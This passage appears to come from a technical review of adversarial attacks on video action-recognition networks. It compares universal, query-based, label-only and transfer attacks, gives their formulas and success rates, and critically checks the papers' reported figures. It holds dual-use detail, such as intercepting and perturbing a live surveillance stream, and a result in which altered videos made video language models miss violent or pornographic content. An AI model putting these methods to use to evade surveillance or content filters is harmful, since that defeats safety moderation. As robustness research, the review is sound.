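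Xie and colleagues' test of different starting times is weaker than it looks. They started adding U3D at ten different moments in each video, half a second apart, and the success rates on UCF101 stayed within 1.4 points of those in the table. But they also started classifying at the first altered frame, so the perturbation always started together with the first clip, and with every later clip too unless the clips overlapped. The test therefore varied the content of the video more than the alignment between the perturbation and the clips. They also say that the videos last at least 15 seconds, which cannot be true of UCF101 as a whole, where the average is about seven.

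Xie and colleagues got better evidence about live streams from a small trial on a real network. One computer acted as a surveillance camera and sent unencrypted video to another, which acted as the server. A third intercepted the stream, decoded the video, added the noise, encoded it again and sent it on. On five UCF101 videos this took 0.014 to 0.017 seconds per frame, less than half the 0.04 seconds between frames at 25 frames per second. The attack changed the action label in 44 of 50 attempts, ten on each of five videos.

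U3D therefore survived video compression in most attempts, which partly resolves the earlier doubt about man-in-the-middle attacks. Smooth noise probably survives better than PGD's fine detail, because compression mainly discards fine detail.

U3D may also be harder to see than the cyclic perturbation. Xie and colleagues asked students whether paired videos differed. The students noticed U3D in 14 of 386 pairs (3.6%), and reported a difference in 7 of 354 identical pairs (2.0%). They noticed the cyclic perturbation in 304 of 356 pairs (85.4%), although Li and colleagues describe their perturbations as "quasi-imperceptible". The cyclic perturbation's budget is slightly larger, 10 levels instead of 8, but that hardly explains the gap. Its nearly fixed pattern may also stand out against a moving scene.

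### Frames added at the end

An attacker can also leave the original frames alone. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, add a few frames with a message such as "thanks for watching" to the end of a video and perturb only those. A viewer expects such frames and has no original to compare them with. To find one perturbation E for N videos, the attacker minimises

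$$\lambda\|E\|_\infty-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\alpha_nL(F(\hat x_n),y_n)$$

where x̂_n is video n with the perturbed frames attached and α_n is its weight. The table compares this attack on UCF101 with a universal perturbation of the original frames. All five networks use 3D convolutions, although P3D splits each into a spatial and a temporal part.

| Network | Original frames perturbed | Added frames perturbed |
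|---|---|---|
| C3D | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 3D ResNet | 45.2% | 96.6% |
| P3D | 20.7% | 98.4% |
| I3D, built from ResNet | 95.4% | 98.1% |
| I3D, built from Inception | 2.6% | 69.3% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the shared frames move every video closer to the boundary between classes. They also argue that the updates for different videos point in more similar directions, so the updates cancel less. The second idea makes sense because the perturbed frames have the same content in every video, but Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a diagram and don't measure the directions.

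On four of the five networks, the attack that adds frames also used a larger average perturbation per altered frame than the other attack, more than three times as large on the Inception version of I3D. The exception was the ResNet version, where adding frames needed a smaller perturbation and still succeeded slightly more often. On C3D, adding frames barely improved the success rate despite the larger perturbation.

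The test design also favours the attack. Chen and colleagues gave the networks 28 frames in total, always including the added ones. An average UCF101 video has about 180 frames, enough for six such clips before the ending. A classifier that averages its scores over all clips would receive about six unaltered clips for each one that contains the message, so its label for the video might well stay the same.

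For the same reason, this attack is of little use on a live stream. A surveillance feed has no end where a closing message would look natural, and the action the attacker wants to hide may be over before any added frame reaches the classifier. The method suits someone who uploads finished videos and wants to reuse one ending for all of them.

### Universal perturbations computed from image networks

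All of these attacks use a video network, either the one under attack or a surrogate. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) instead describes a universal video perturbation computed entirely from image networks. The method jointly minimises the similarity between the original and altered frames, as in an ordinary feature attack on images, and the similarity between the perturbations for neighbouring frames.

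Frame-by-frame attacks are weak against filters that compare successive frames, and the second quantity addresses this. Making the perturbations on neighbouring frames differ gives such a filter a change to detect, even without gradients from a video network. By contrast, Li and colleagues produced perturbations for UCF101 that varied little over time, but they had C3D's gradients and needed to fool only C3D.

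The paper reports that the resulting perturbation works regardless of shifts in time and on videos of any length. The attacker would then not need to know the network's clip length, as the cyclic perturbation assumes, since Li and colleagues trained it only for 16-frame clips. An attacker who doesn't know which network is in use may not know its clip length either. The new perturbation is likely to be more visible, because a perturbation that changes sharply from frame to frame flickers.

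## How many queries does an attack need when the gradients are hidden?

A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient, but can estimate it by changing the clip slightly and recording how the scores change. PGD can then use this estimate in place of the true gradient. Each change the attacker tries requires a query, and queries take time, may cost money and may attract attention. Researchers therefore compare these attacks by the number of queries they use.

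### Estimating a gradient from scores

The most direct method changes one value at a time, a little up and a little down. At two queries per value, a single gradient for C3D takes 1,204,224 queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead change all the values of an image at once in random directions, a method known as natural evolution strategies (NES). Let P(x) be the score the attacker wants to raise and u₁, …, uₙ lists of normally distributed random numbers, one number per input value. The estimate is

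$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i)-P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

where σ is a small step. Each direction takes two queries. If the score rises along u_i, the direction enters the sum with a positive weight, and if the score falls, with a negative one.

With enough directions the noise averages out, but "enough" depends on the number of values N. When n is much smaller than N, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is about

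$$\cos(\hat g,g)\approx\sqrt{n/N}$$

For C3D, a gradient estimate from 24 directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.006 with the true gradient. Reaching 0.1 would take about 6,000 directions, or 12,000 queries at two per direction. An input with four times as many values needs four times as many queries for an equally accurate estimate.

An attack can succeed even with a very poor gradient estimate. Under an l-infinity budget, a step of size ε along the signs of the estimate raises the loss by roughly 0.8ε√n‖g‖₂, to first order, which does not depend on N if ‖g‖₂ stays the same. A larger N makes each sign less reliable but gives the attacker more values to change, and the two effects cancel. The number of queries needed for a successful attack may therefore grow much more slowly than the number needed for an accurate gradient, which grows in proportion to N.

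### V-BAD, one weight per patch

Jiang and colleagues use NES to correct the frame-by-frame guesses that they get from image networks. In their attack, V-BAD, each step on a 32-frame clip goes as follows:

1. Run the frames through three public image networks and average the resulting perturbations. This is the tentative perturbation.
2. Cut it into 8 × 8 patches per frame, 2,048 in all, and scale each patch to length 1. Call the patches u⁽¹⁾, …, u⁽ᴹ⁾.
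3. Use 48 queries and NES to estimate a weight v_m for each patch, which measures how the loss changes when the attacker adds that patch to the clip.
4. Add up the weighted patches: ĝ = Σ v_m u⁽ᵐ⁾.
5. Take one PGD step along the sign of ĝ.

Because the last step keeps only signs, the sign of a weight matters but its size does not. (The pseudocode for the targeted attack leaves out the sign, so the sizes may matter there.)

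V-BAD estimates 2,048 weights instead of millions of pixel values, but this reduction does not by itself save queries. The patches can represent only a small part of the true gradient. If their patterns were random, that loss would exactly cancel the gain from having fewer numbers to estimate. V-BAD saves queries only to the extent that the image networks' patterns resemble the video network's gradient better than random noise does.

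The image networks' patterns help slightly. On UCF101, Jiang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.0047 between V-BAD's corrected perturbation and the true gradient. Plain NES on single pixels reached 0.0030 with twice as many queries per estimate. (The formula above predicts 0.0032 for plain NES, if the frames have I3D's usual 224 × 224 pixels.) With V-BAD's 48 queries, random patterns would give a cosine of about 0.0022, so the image networks roughly double it. The tentative perturbation had a cosine of −0.0003, practically zero, before correction, so its patterns are useful only after the queries have fixed the sign of each patch.

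In their main test on I3D, Jiang and colleagues took one correctly labelled video from each UCF101 class and let the attack change each pixel value by up to 5% of its range, about 13 levels. The untargeted attack made I3D misclassify all 101 videos and needed 3,642 queries on average. The targeted attack succeeded on 98.0% of the videos and needed an average of 60,687 queries.

Targeted attacks need more queries partly because V-BAD's attacker sees only the top label and its probability, so the desired class's probability stays hidden until that class ranks first. V-BAD therefore starts from a video of the desired class and gradually moves it towards the original, keeping the desired label on top, until the difference is within the allowed limit. Across three datasets and two networks, I3D and a CNN+LSTM, its targeted attacks succeeded on more than 93% of videos, with averages of 34,000 to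 84,000 queries.

In a smaller test on 20 UCF101 classes, V-BAD needed 107,499 queries on average when its tentative perturbations were random, 57,361 when they came from one image network, and 49,797 when they came from three. Using one image network therefore gave most of the reduction in queries.

### Is a clip as cheap to attack as an image?

Jiang and colleagues claim that V-BAD needs about as many queries as the best black-box attacks on images, despite the larger inputs. They cite Ilyas and colleagues, who attacked the image network Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using the same budget and a random target class for each picture. When the attacker could see all the scores, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of the pictures with a median of 11,550 queries. When the attacker could see only the top label and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6% with a median of 49,624.

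V-BAD works with the same restricted output as the image attack that needed 49,624 queries, so that is the figure to compare with V-BAD's 60,687. The two are close, but 49,624 is a median and 60,687 is a mean over successful attacks. V-BAD also uses image networks, which the image attack did not.

The plain NES version that Jiang and colleagues ran as a baseline is better evidence of how the extra values affect the number of queries. It took 104,986 queries on average for a targeted attack on I3D, about twice the figure for images, even though a clip has about 18 times as many values as an image at the networks' usual frame sizes.

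The claim is roughly right, but it overstates V-BAD's contribution. Jiang and colleagues write that image attacks need about 100,000 queries on ImageNet and that video attacks generally need a hundred times more, or about 10 million. But their own baseline needed about 100,000. The cancellation under an l-infinity budget would explain this difference, though the comparison also mixes different networks and numbers of classes.

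### Noise that follows the motion, or zooms

*Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) takes its patterns from the movement in the video, whereas V-BAD takes them from image networks. The attack finds how far each pixel has moved, using either optical flow or the motion vectors already computed by video compression. It then gives a pixel with movement (u, v) the noise value stored at position (u, v) of a random noise frame, so pixels that move alike get the same noise. If someone waves in front of a still wall, for example, the whole wall gets one value.

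The attack also keeps a running estimate g instead of starting afresh at every step. Let J be the lead of the correct class over the runner-up, which the attacker wants to reduce, and r the structured noise. The update is

$$g\leftarrow g+\eta\,\frac{J(x+s(g+cr))-J(x+s(g-cr))}{s\,c}\,r$$

with small constants s, c and η. The clip then moves one step against the sign of g. An iteration takes three queries, two for the update and one to check the label.

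On I3D and UCF101, with perturbations limited to 3% of the pixel range, the sampler succeeded on 98.02% of videos with an average of 4,748 queries, while V-BAD succeeded on 97.03% with 8,819. Using the video's real motion helps reduce the number of queries. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the motion with random numbers wherever something moved in 30 videos, the average rose from 6,876 queries to 13,773.

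However, their attacker sees the scores of the two leading classes before the softmax, which V-BAD's attacker does not. When they based J on probabilities instead, the average number of queries rose to 13,217 and the success rate fell from 100% to 90%. Some of the advantage over V-BAD may therefore come from access to these scores.

GEO-TRAP, by Li, Aich and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Black Box Video Classifiers*, keeps the running estimate but ignores the video's own motion. It draws one random noise frame and makes a copy for each frame of the clip by zooming and shifting it. Noise at position (u, v) moves in frame t to

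$$p=z_t\,u+a_t,\qquad q=z_t\,v+b_t$$

where the zoom z_t and the shifts a_t and b_t are random. For C3D, that makes 37,632 random numbers for the noise frame and 48 for the movements, instead of 602,112.

Li, Aich and colleagues report that GEO-TRAP needed 73.55% fewer queries than the motion sampler for targeted attacks on Jester. The savings on UCF101 are mostly smaller. For untargeted attacks at a budget of 10 levels, it needed 20% fewer queries on C3D, 34% fewer on I3D and 67% fewer on SlowFast. Much of the method may also be unnecessary on UCF101. In their supplement, zooming without shifting did slightly better on C3D, with 87.6% success and 9,991 queries instead of 86.2% and 11,490.

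### Attackers who see only the label

All of these methods use at least one score. If a service returns only a label, a small change to the clip usually leaves the output the same, so the attacker learns nothing about the gradient from that change.

Ilyas and colleagues substitute for the missing score by adding random noise to the altered image many times and counting how often the desired label appears. That share rises as the image moves deeper into the desired class, but each measurement takes many queries. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 ImageNet images with a median of 2.7 million queries, 54 times as many as when the top score was available.

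One commercial image service charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, V-BAD's average untargeted attack would cost about $3, its targeted attack about $140, and the label-only attack on an image about $6,500.

Opt-attack, another label-only method from image work, instead measures the distance from the original input to the point where the label changes. It picks a direction θ towards an input of another class and finds this distance, d(θ), by binary search. Each query returns only a label, but d(θ) varies smoothly with θ, so the attacker can estimate its gradient and look for the direction with the shortest distance. The adversarial example is x + d(θ)θ, where x is the original input.

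*Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applied Opt-attack to C3D on UCF101. The median was 17,998 queries for untargeted attacks and 207,945 for targeted ones. Both medians are far below 2.7 million, but Opt-attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change pixel values. It changed them by an average of 4.3 levels in untargeted attacks and 9.1 in targeted ones, and single values could change by much more.

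### Choosing frames and regions

The heuristic attack by Wei, Chen and colleagues reduces Opt-attack's search by perturbing only part of the clip. It removes each frame's perturbation in turn and checks C3D's top label and its probability. If C3D still gives a wrong label with high confidence, that frame's perturbation matters little. The attack drops such frames from the perturbation first, and in the remaining frames it alters only the regions that a saliency detector marks as prominent. Because it ranks frames by probability, it is no longer a label-only attack.

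For untargeted attacks on C3D, choosing both frames and regions cut the median number of queries by 28%, to 12,940. Choosing frames alone cut it by only 9%. For targeted attacks, choosing frames alone raised the median by half, to 313,229, because the selection took about 40% of the queries. Adding regions lowered it to 167,217 but made the changes to the pixels larger. The attack succeeded on every video, but it starts from a clip of another class, so it can hardly fail when the perturbation has no limit.

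In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) train two agents, programs that learn by trial and reward. One chooses frames, and the other chooses a large patch in each frame and then a smaller patch inside it. The attack adds noise, blur or dead pixels there until the label changes, then removes any changes that weren't needed. Using noise, it fooled C3D on 96% of UCF101 videos with an average of 2,829 queries. The earlier AstFocus attack also uses agents to choose frames and patches, but then estimates gradients with NES. It reached 90% with an average of 4,224 queries.

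These query counts probably understate how many queries an attack needs. They are averages over test videos and apparently leave out the queries the agents made to the same network while training on other videos. Someone who wants to alter a single video would have to train the agents too. The changes are also large, since the noise has a variance of 0.005, which on a scale from 0 to 1 means typical changes of about 18 levels out of 255.

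*StyleFool* (2022) saves queries in a different way, by changing the video's visual style to move it close to the boundary between two classes before starting the usual search. It reports 43% fewer queries than V-BAD and 83% fewer than a method it calls H-Opt, apparently the heuristic attack. But restyling has no limit on pixel changes, so part of the saving comes from allowing changes that V-BAD doesn't. Instead of such a limit, *StyleFool* relies on a user study to argue that people can't tell the altered videos from the originals.

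### Which query counts can be compared?

The table gives budgets as the largest change in levels out of 255. Query counts are means unless marked as medians.

| Source | Attack | Network | Dataset | Budget | Aim | Test videos | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Plain NES | I3D | UCF101 | 12.8 | untargeted | 101 | 98.0% | 11,571 |
| | V-BAD | I3D | UCF101 | 12.8 | untargeted | 101 | 100% | 3,642 |
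| | Plain NES | I3D | UCF101 | 12.8 | targeted | 101 | 96.0% | 104,986 |
| | V-BAD | I3D | UCF101 | 12.8 | targeted | 101 | 98.0% | 60,687 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Plain NES | I3D | UCF101 | 7.7 | untargeted | 101 | 69.2% | 23,531 |
| | V-BAD | I3D | UCF101 | 7.7 | untargeted | 101 | 97.0% | 8,819 |
| | Motion sampler | I3D | UCF101 | 7.7 | untargeted | 101 | 98.0% | 4,748 |
| Li, Aich and colleagues | Motion sampler | I3D | UCF101 | 10 | untargeted | 101 | 94.4% | 7,400 |
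| | GEO-TRAP | I3D | UCF101 | 10 | untargeted | 101 | 97.4% | 4,887 |
| | Motion sampler | C3D | UCF101 | 10 | untargeted | 101 | 81.6% | 14,336 |
| | GEO-TRAP | C3D | UCF101 | 10 | untargeted | 101 | 86.2% | 11,490 |
| | Motion sampler | C3D | UCF101 | 10 | targeted | 101 | 71.1% | 100,467 |
| | GEO-TRAP | C3D | UCF101 | 10 | targeted | 101 | 85.8% | 71,820 |
| Wei, Chen and colleagues | Opt-attack (labels only) | C3D | UCF101 | none | untargeted | not stated | 100% | 17,998 (median) |
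| | Heuristic | C3D | UCF101 | none | untargeted | not stated | 100% | 12,940 (median) |
| Ramesh Babu and colleagues | V-BAD | C3D | UCF101 | not stated | untargeted | not stated | 75% | 4,890 |
| | GEO-TRAP | C3D | UCF101 | not stated | untargeted | not stated | 75% | 7,045 |
| | Agents, noise | C3D | UCF101 | none | untargeted | not stated | 96% | 2,829 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | NES, top score | Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 12.8 | targeted | 1,000 images | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
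| | NES, labels only | Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 12.8 | targeted | 100 images | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |

Only rows with the same source, network, budget and aim are comparable. Even then, comparisons between the rows from Ramesh Babu and colleagues are doubtful, because they state a limit of 10,000 queries per video but list an average of 14,160 for the heuristic attack, which is impossible under that limit.

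The sources also differ in how they count failed attacks. Jiang and colleagues average over successful attacks only, Zhang and colleagues count each failure as 60,000 queries, and Li, Aich and colleagues include failures in the average under the same limit. If every failed GEO-TRAP attack on C3D used all 60,000 queries, failures account for 8,280 of its untargeted average of 11,490, and its successful attacks took about 3,700 queries each, compared with about 4,000 for the motion sampler. GEO-TRAP's advantage on C3D is therefore mainly that it fails less often.

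Results for the same attack can vary widely between papers. The heuristic attack's success rate against C3D on UCF101 is 100% according to Wei, Chen and colleagues, 70.2% according to Li, Aich and colleagues, and 30% according to Ramesh Babu and colleagues. The motion sampler took 4,748 queries on Zhang and colleagues' I3D but 9,242 on the I3D that Li, Aich and colleagues trained, even though the second test allowed slightly larger perturbations, of up to 8 levels. The I3D that took more queries had a clean accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 93.55% for the other, although Zhang and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks are harder to fool.

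Query counts also vary by chance. When Li, Aich and colleagues repeated a targeted GEO-TRAP attack on Jester five times, the average ranged from 5,758 to 11,782 queries. A 20% difference in one run on 101 videos is weak evidence on its own, but GEO-TRAP used fewer queries than the motion sampler at each of three budgets on all four networks they tested on UCF101.

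## Do perturbations made on one network fool another?

An attacker who can't send thousands of queries to the network they want to fool (the victim), or who fears that doing so would attract attention, can compute a perturbation on a surrogate network instead. They then submit only the finished clip to the victim.

Transfer requires the gradients of the two networks to agree to some extent. Write s for the surrogate's gradient and v for the victim's. One step of size ε along the signs of s raises the victim's loss by approximately

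$$\Delta L_v\approx\epsilon\sum_k v_k\,\mathrm{sign}(s_k)=(2p-1)\,\epsilon\,\|v\|_1$$

where p is the share of input values at which the two signs agree. (The second half assumes they agree equally often for large and small gradients.) With unrelated gradients, p is 0.5 and the effect is zero. With p = 0.625, a transferred perturbation of 16 levels has the same first-order effect as one of 4 levels computed on the victim itself. Kinfu and Vidal's undefended network lost nearly all its accuracy at 4 levels, so modest agreement may be enough when the budget is large. Their attack was PGD, though, which corrects its direction at every step, and a transferred perturbation gets no such corrections from the victim.

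### Overfitting to the surrogate's timing

PGD follows the surrogate's gradient closely, including details that no other network shares. Researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a network that memorises its training examples. In a 3D network, some of these details concern time. Hwang and colleagues found that I3D and SlowFast are vulnerable at different frames, so a perturbation timed for one may be badly timed for the other.

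*Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tests how much an ordinary white-box attack depends on timing, using two modified versions of the attack. In one, the perturbation is identical in every frame. In the other, it can vary between frames but is computed without taking time into account. Both versions consistently fooled the attacked network less often than the full attack, so some of a perturbation's strength comes from a pattern over time that another network may not respond to.

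Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, checked whether different networks depend on the same frames. They used three designs, each with a 50-layer and a 101-layer 3D ResNet as its backbone. NL is I3D with added "non-local" blocks, which let every position in the clip draw on all the others. SlowFast has its two pathways, and TPN combines features from several depths to handle actions at different speeds. One of their measures of a frame's importance is how much the loss rises when that frame is blacked out:

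$$p_i=L(F(x\cdot M_i),y)-L(F(x),y)$$

where the mask M_i sets frame i to zero. They ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics clips by importance for each network and computed the rank correlation between networks, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The correlations in the published version by Wei and colleagues are low. For blacked-out frames, they range from 0.06 to 0.13 between networks of different designs and from 0.19 to 0.28 between the two depths of one design. A measure based on attention maps shows a larger gap, with values of at most 0.24 between designs and 0.41 to 0.74 between depths of the same design.

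These figures support the idea that each design relies on different frames, but they may exaggerate the differences. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so blacking out either one should raise the loss by almost the same amount, and small chance variations can then determine the ranking. This could be why even NL-50 and NL-101 reach only 0.26 on this measure.

### Averaging over shifted clips

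To make the perturbation less dependent on the surrogate's timing, Wei and colleagues average the gradient over copies of the clip that they have shifted in time:

$$g=\sum_{i=-L}^{L}\omega_i\,\mathrm{TR}_{-i}\Big(\nabla_x L\big(F(\mathrm{TR}_i(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big)$$

TR_i shifts the clip cyclically by i frames, and TR_{−i} shifts the resulting gradient back so that each part lines up with its original frame. The attacker then takes an ordinary step along the sign of g. The L in the limits of the sum is the largest shift, set to 7, so each step requires fifteen passes through the surrogate instead of one. The weights ω_i follow a bell curve, with about 17% of the total on the unshifted clip and about 0.2% on each seven-frame shift.

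Temporal translation moves the video and the perturbation together, unlike the shifts used to train universal perturbations, so each frame keeps its perturbation while its position in the surrogate's input changes. If the surrogate is sensitive mainly to every fourth frame, an attack without shifts takes the signs for the other frames from very weak gradients. Shifting puts each frame in a sensitive position for some of the fifteen passes, and those passes contribute most to its average gradient.

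Wei and colleagues computed perturbations on the three 101-layer networks and tested them on the others. They used one clip per class that all six networks labelled correctly, and a limit of 16 levels, twice the usual 8. The average success rate was 48.60% on UCF101 and 61.56% on Kinetics-400.

The table compares three transfer methods developed for images, first applied unchanged and then combined with temporal translation. Spatial translation averages over copies shifted horizontally and vertically, momentum carries part of each step's direction into the next, and the third method disrupts attention maps.

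| Method | UCF101, unchanged | UCF101, combined | Kinetics-400, unchanged | Kinetics-400, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial translation, 1 step | 45.96% | 52.48% | 54.38% | 63.22% |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 33.58% | 44.80% | 40.60% | 63.50% |
| Attention maps, 10 steps | 9.98% | 12.87% | 8.52% | 10.58% |

Temporal translation improves every row, but used alone it reaches 48.60% on UCF101, less than three points above spatial translation's 45.96%, and 101 test clips are too few to establish a difference that small. The gain also depends on the surrogate. With NL-101 or SlowFast-101, Wei and colleagues report improvements of more than 30% over the plain ten-step attack on every victim. Temporal translation adds little with TPN-101, which they conclude is less sensitive to temporal patterns.

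Ten-step attacks fooled other networks less often than single-step attacks. With NL-101 as the surrogate, temporal translation with bell-curve weights succeeded on 66.80% of clips in one step and 51.35% in ten. Wei and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since more steps follow the surrogate's gradient more closely. But the ten-step perturbations may also be smaller. A single step changes nearly every value by the full 16 levels, while each of the ten steps changes it by 1.6, so a value reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign changed at random, the typical change would be about 5 levels. Momentum keeps the steps pointing the same way, which makes the final perturbation larger and may be part of why momentum helps.

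(Their own results also vary. What appears to be the same ten-step setting scores 51.35% in one comparison and 43.37% in another.)

### Perturbations from an image network

The same four researchers, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, also describe an attack that needs no video network. It runs each frame through an image classifier trained on ImageNet and changes the frame so that the classifier's internal features point in a different direction:

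$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f_l(x_t+\delta),\,f_l(x_t)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where x_t is frame t and f_l(x_t) are its features in layer l. The attacker treats every frame separately, takes 60 optimisation steps, and puts the altered frames back in order. The method uses no action labels, because it only pushes the features away from where they were.

At the last layer before the scores, turning the features 90 degrees from their original direction changes the label by lowering the correct class's score. The score for class y is the product of a weight vector W_y and the features, so when the network is right, the features point roughly along W_y. In practice, middle layers worked better than the last one, probably because late features are more specific to ImageNet's classes.

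The six victims were again the 50-layer and 101-layer versions of NL, SlowFast and TPN, all 3D convolutional networks. Their accuracy on clean UCF101 videos ranged from 81% to 90%. The perturbation budget was again 16 levels. The table gives success rates averaged over the six victims.

| Image network | UCF101 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 35.8% | 55.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 38.6% | 54.3% |
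| AlexNet | 42.7% | 58.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 62.0% | 75.0% |
| All four together | 65.7% | 77.9% |

Attacks computed on the four image networks together worked better than most of the attacks that Wei and colleagues computed on a video network for comparison. The main exception was on Kinetics-400 with TPN-101 as the surrogate, where the video attacks worked better. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because Kinetics contains more motion, which TPN-101 can capture and an image network can't.

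This success suggests that image and video networks share many features of appearance, such as edges, textures and parts of objects. An attacker who destroys these in every frame leaves the 3D network with little to combine over time. That fits the evidence that C3D recognises most UCF101 actions from appearance. However, the attack works worse on UCF101 than on Kinetics, the opposite of what we would expect if appearance were the whole explanation. The networks are more accurate on UCF101 and choose among fewer classes, so the correct class may lead the others by a larger margin, which would make the attack harder.

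Wei and colleagues also compared the features directly, which is less convincing. They found positive cosine similarities between the average features of image and video networks, but features that have passed through a rectifier are never negative, so even unrelated ones have a positive cosine. They also found that as the attack turned the image network's features away from the original, NL-101's features turned too, with a correlation close to 1. Any perturbation that grows stronger step by step might have the same effect on both. The success rates are better evidence, especially since an earlier image method that flattens features averaged only 14% to 21% on UCF101 with the same budget.

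They are also somewhat at odds with V-BAD, where perturbations from image networks were practically unrelated to the video network's gradient until queries corrected them. V-BAD pushes features towards random noise instead of away from the original, which may explain part of the difference.

### Borrowed backgrounds

Li, Ni and Pang (2025), in *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition*, start from the link between actions and places, such as surfing and the sea. Their attack, BMTC, works as follows:

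1. Pick a random video from each class, remove the people and action-related objects with a segmentation network, and keep one background frame.
2. Fine-tune the surrogate so that it can also recognise which class each background came from.
3. Train a second network by reinforcement learning to choose a background for each frame of the clip, and blend it in at 20% strength.
4. Run ten steps of PGD from the blended clip, pushing the label towards the class of the chosen background and rewarding similar gradients in neighbouring frames.

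A background at 20% strength could change a pixel by up to 51 levels, but PGD's projection cuts every change back to the budget, so the attack starts from only a faint trace of the new scene. Li, Ni and Pang report that BMTC significantly improves transfer to several action-recognition networks on UCF101 and Kinetics-400.

The "transfer reward" used to train the network that chooses backgrounds complicates that claim. Li, Ni and Pang compute this reward from the outputs of black-box target networks. If these are the networks they later attack, BMTC has queried its targets during training, and its results are not comparable with those of temporal translation, which never queries its targets. If they are separate networks, BMTC is a transfer attack with several surrogates.

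### A feature map added to every frame

*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) creates its perturbation without optimisation. The attacker takes an unrelated video, uses optical flow to find the frame with the most movement, and runs that frame through C3D or I3D. The attacker then traces the network's output back to the pixels by guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient computation that discards negative values at each rectifier. This produces a sharp picture of what the network responds to in the frame. The attacker multiplies the picture by 0.4 and adds it to every frame of the video being attacked.

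Tang and colleagues tested their attack on two 3D convolutional networks, C3D and I3D. Without querying either network, the attack fooled C3D on 70% and I3D on 74% of 100 correctly labelled videos from UCF101. The rates on HMDB51 and Kinetics-400 were between 70% and 73%. They also tried the altered videos on two language models that accept video, which failed to recognise violent, criminal or pornographic content in 71% and 76% of cases.

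The changes are fairly large. The reported signal-to-noise ratio for C3D, 29 decibels, corresponds to a typical change of about 9 pixel levels, and the change must be larger in outlines, where the added picture is concentrated. At a quarter of the strength, the success rate on C3D falls to 27%. The attacked I3D was also a weak classifier. Its accuracy on UCF101 was 61.7%, compared with about 98% for Carreira and Zisserman's full version.

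It is also unclear how much the attack depends on the source network. Guided backpropagation often produces something like a line drawing of the frame, and the output of an ordinary edge filter might work just as well at the same strength. Tang and colleagues found that the choice of frame matters, since using a random frame lowered the success rate on C3D to 53%, but the frame with the most movement may also have the strongest outlines.

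### Attacking through a public foundation model

Many developers now start from a video foundation model, a large published network already trained on general video. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, use the foundation model itself as the surrogate. Their attack changes the model's output features as much as possible and requires no knowledge of the task a developer has adapted it for. It also compares each clean frame with the altered versions of other frames, and pushes the features of neighbouring altered frames apart.

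They give a formula for when this should work. A network's gradient is a product of one matrix per layer, which describes how that layer's output responds to its input. If J_i is the matrix for layer i in the published network and H_i the change that fine-tuning makes to it, the victim's gradient differs from the surrogate's in proportion to

$$\prod_{i=1}^{m}(J_i+H_i)-\prod_{i=1}^{m}J_i$$

If a developer freezes the published layers and trains only a new final part, every H_i is zero, and the attacker knows the victim network exactly except for that new part. Fine-tuning the published layers makes the H_i nonzero, and the differences can build up over many layers.

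Lu and colleagues mainly tested VideoMAE, a transformer, and four systems that detect when actions occur in long videos. The perturbations could change pixel values by at most 8 levels. On the THUMOS14 dataset, three detectors built on a frozen VideoMAE fell from a mean average precision of about 50% to less than 0.5%. The fourth, AdaTAD, which fine-tunes VideoMAE, fell from 53.17% to 4.07%. With a simpler iterative attack, the frozen detectors fell to about 7% or 8% and AdaTAD to 21.08%. Lu and colleagues also attacked multimodal language models. None of these results is for a 3D convolutional classifier on UCF101, so they show only that related systems are vulnerable.

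They are still relevant to UCF101, where most networks begin with pretrained weights. Lu and colleagues' formula also applies when an attacker downloads the same Kinetics network that the victim's developer fine-tuned. The detectors also fit the formula's prediction that sharing more weights makes transfer easier, although AdaTAD differs from the other three detectors in more than fine-tuning.

Researchers disagree about how the perturbation should vary over time. BMTC favours similar gradients in neighbouring frames, FeatureFool adds the same image to every frame, and Lu and colleagues push the features of neighbouring frames apart. Pushing features apart contributes little to the success of Lu and colleagues' attack. Adding this step to their simplest version lowered the remaining average precision only from 10.98% to 9.90%, while comparing clean frames with altered ones lowered it to 4.00%.

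### What surrogate and victim have in common

The surrogates and victims in these experiments often have a lot in common, while an attacker's surrogate may share nothing with an unknown service. All six victims of the image-network attack have 3D ResNet backbones and were trained first on Kinetics-400 and then on UCF101. The temporal translation tests used the same six designs, so every surrogate in those tests had the same type of backbone as its victims. Networks trained on the same videos may also learn the same shortcuts from objects and scenery. Any of these similarities could make transfer look easier than it would be against an unfamiliar network.

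(The choice of test clips probably works in the opposite direction. A clip that all six networks label correctly is likely to be an easy one, and therefore harder to disguise.)

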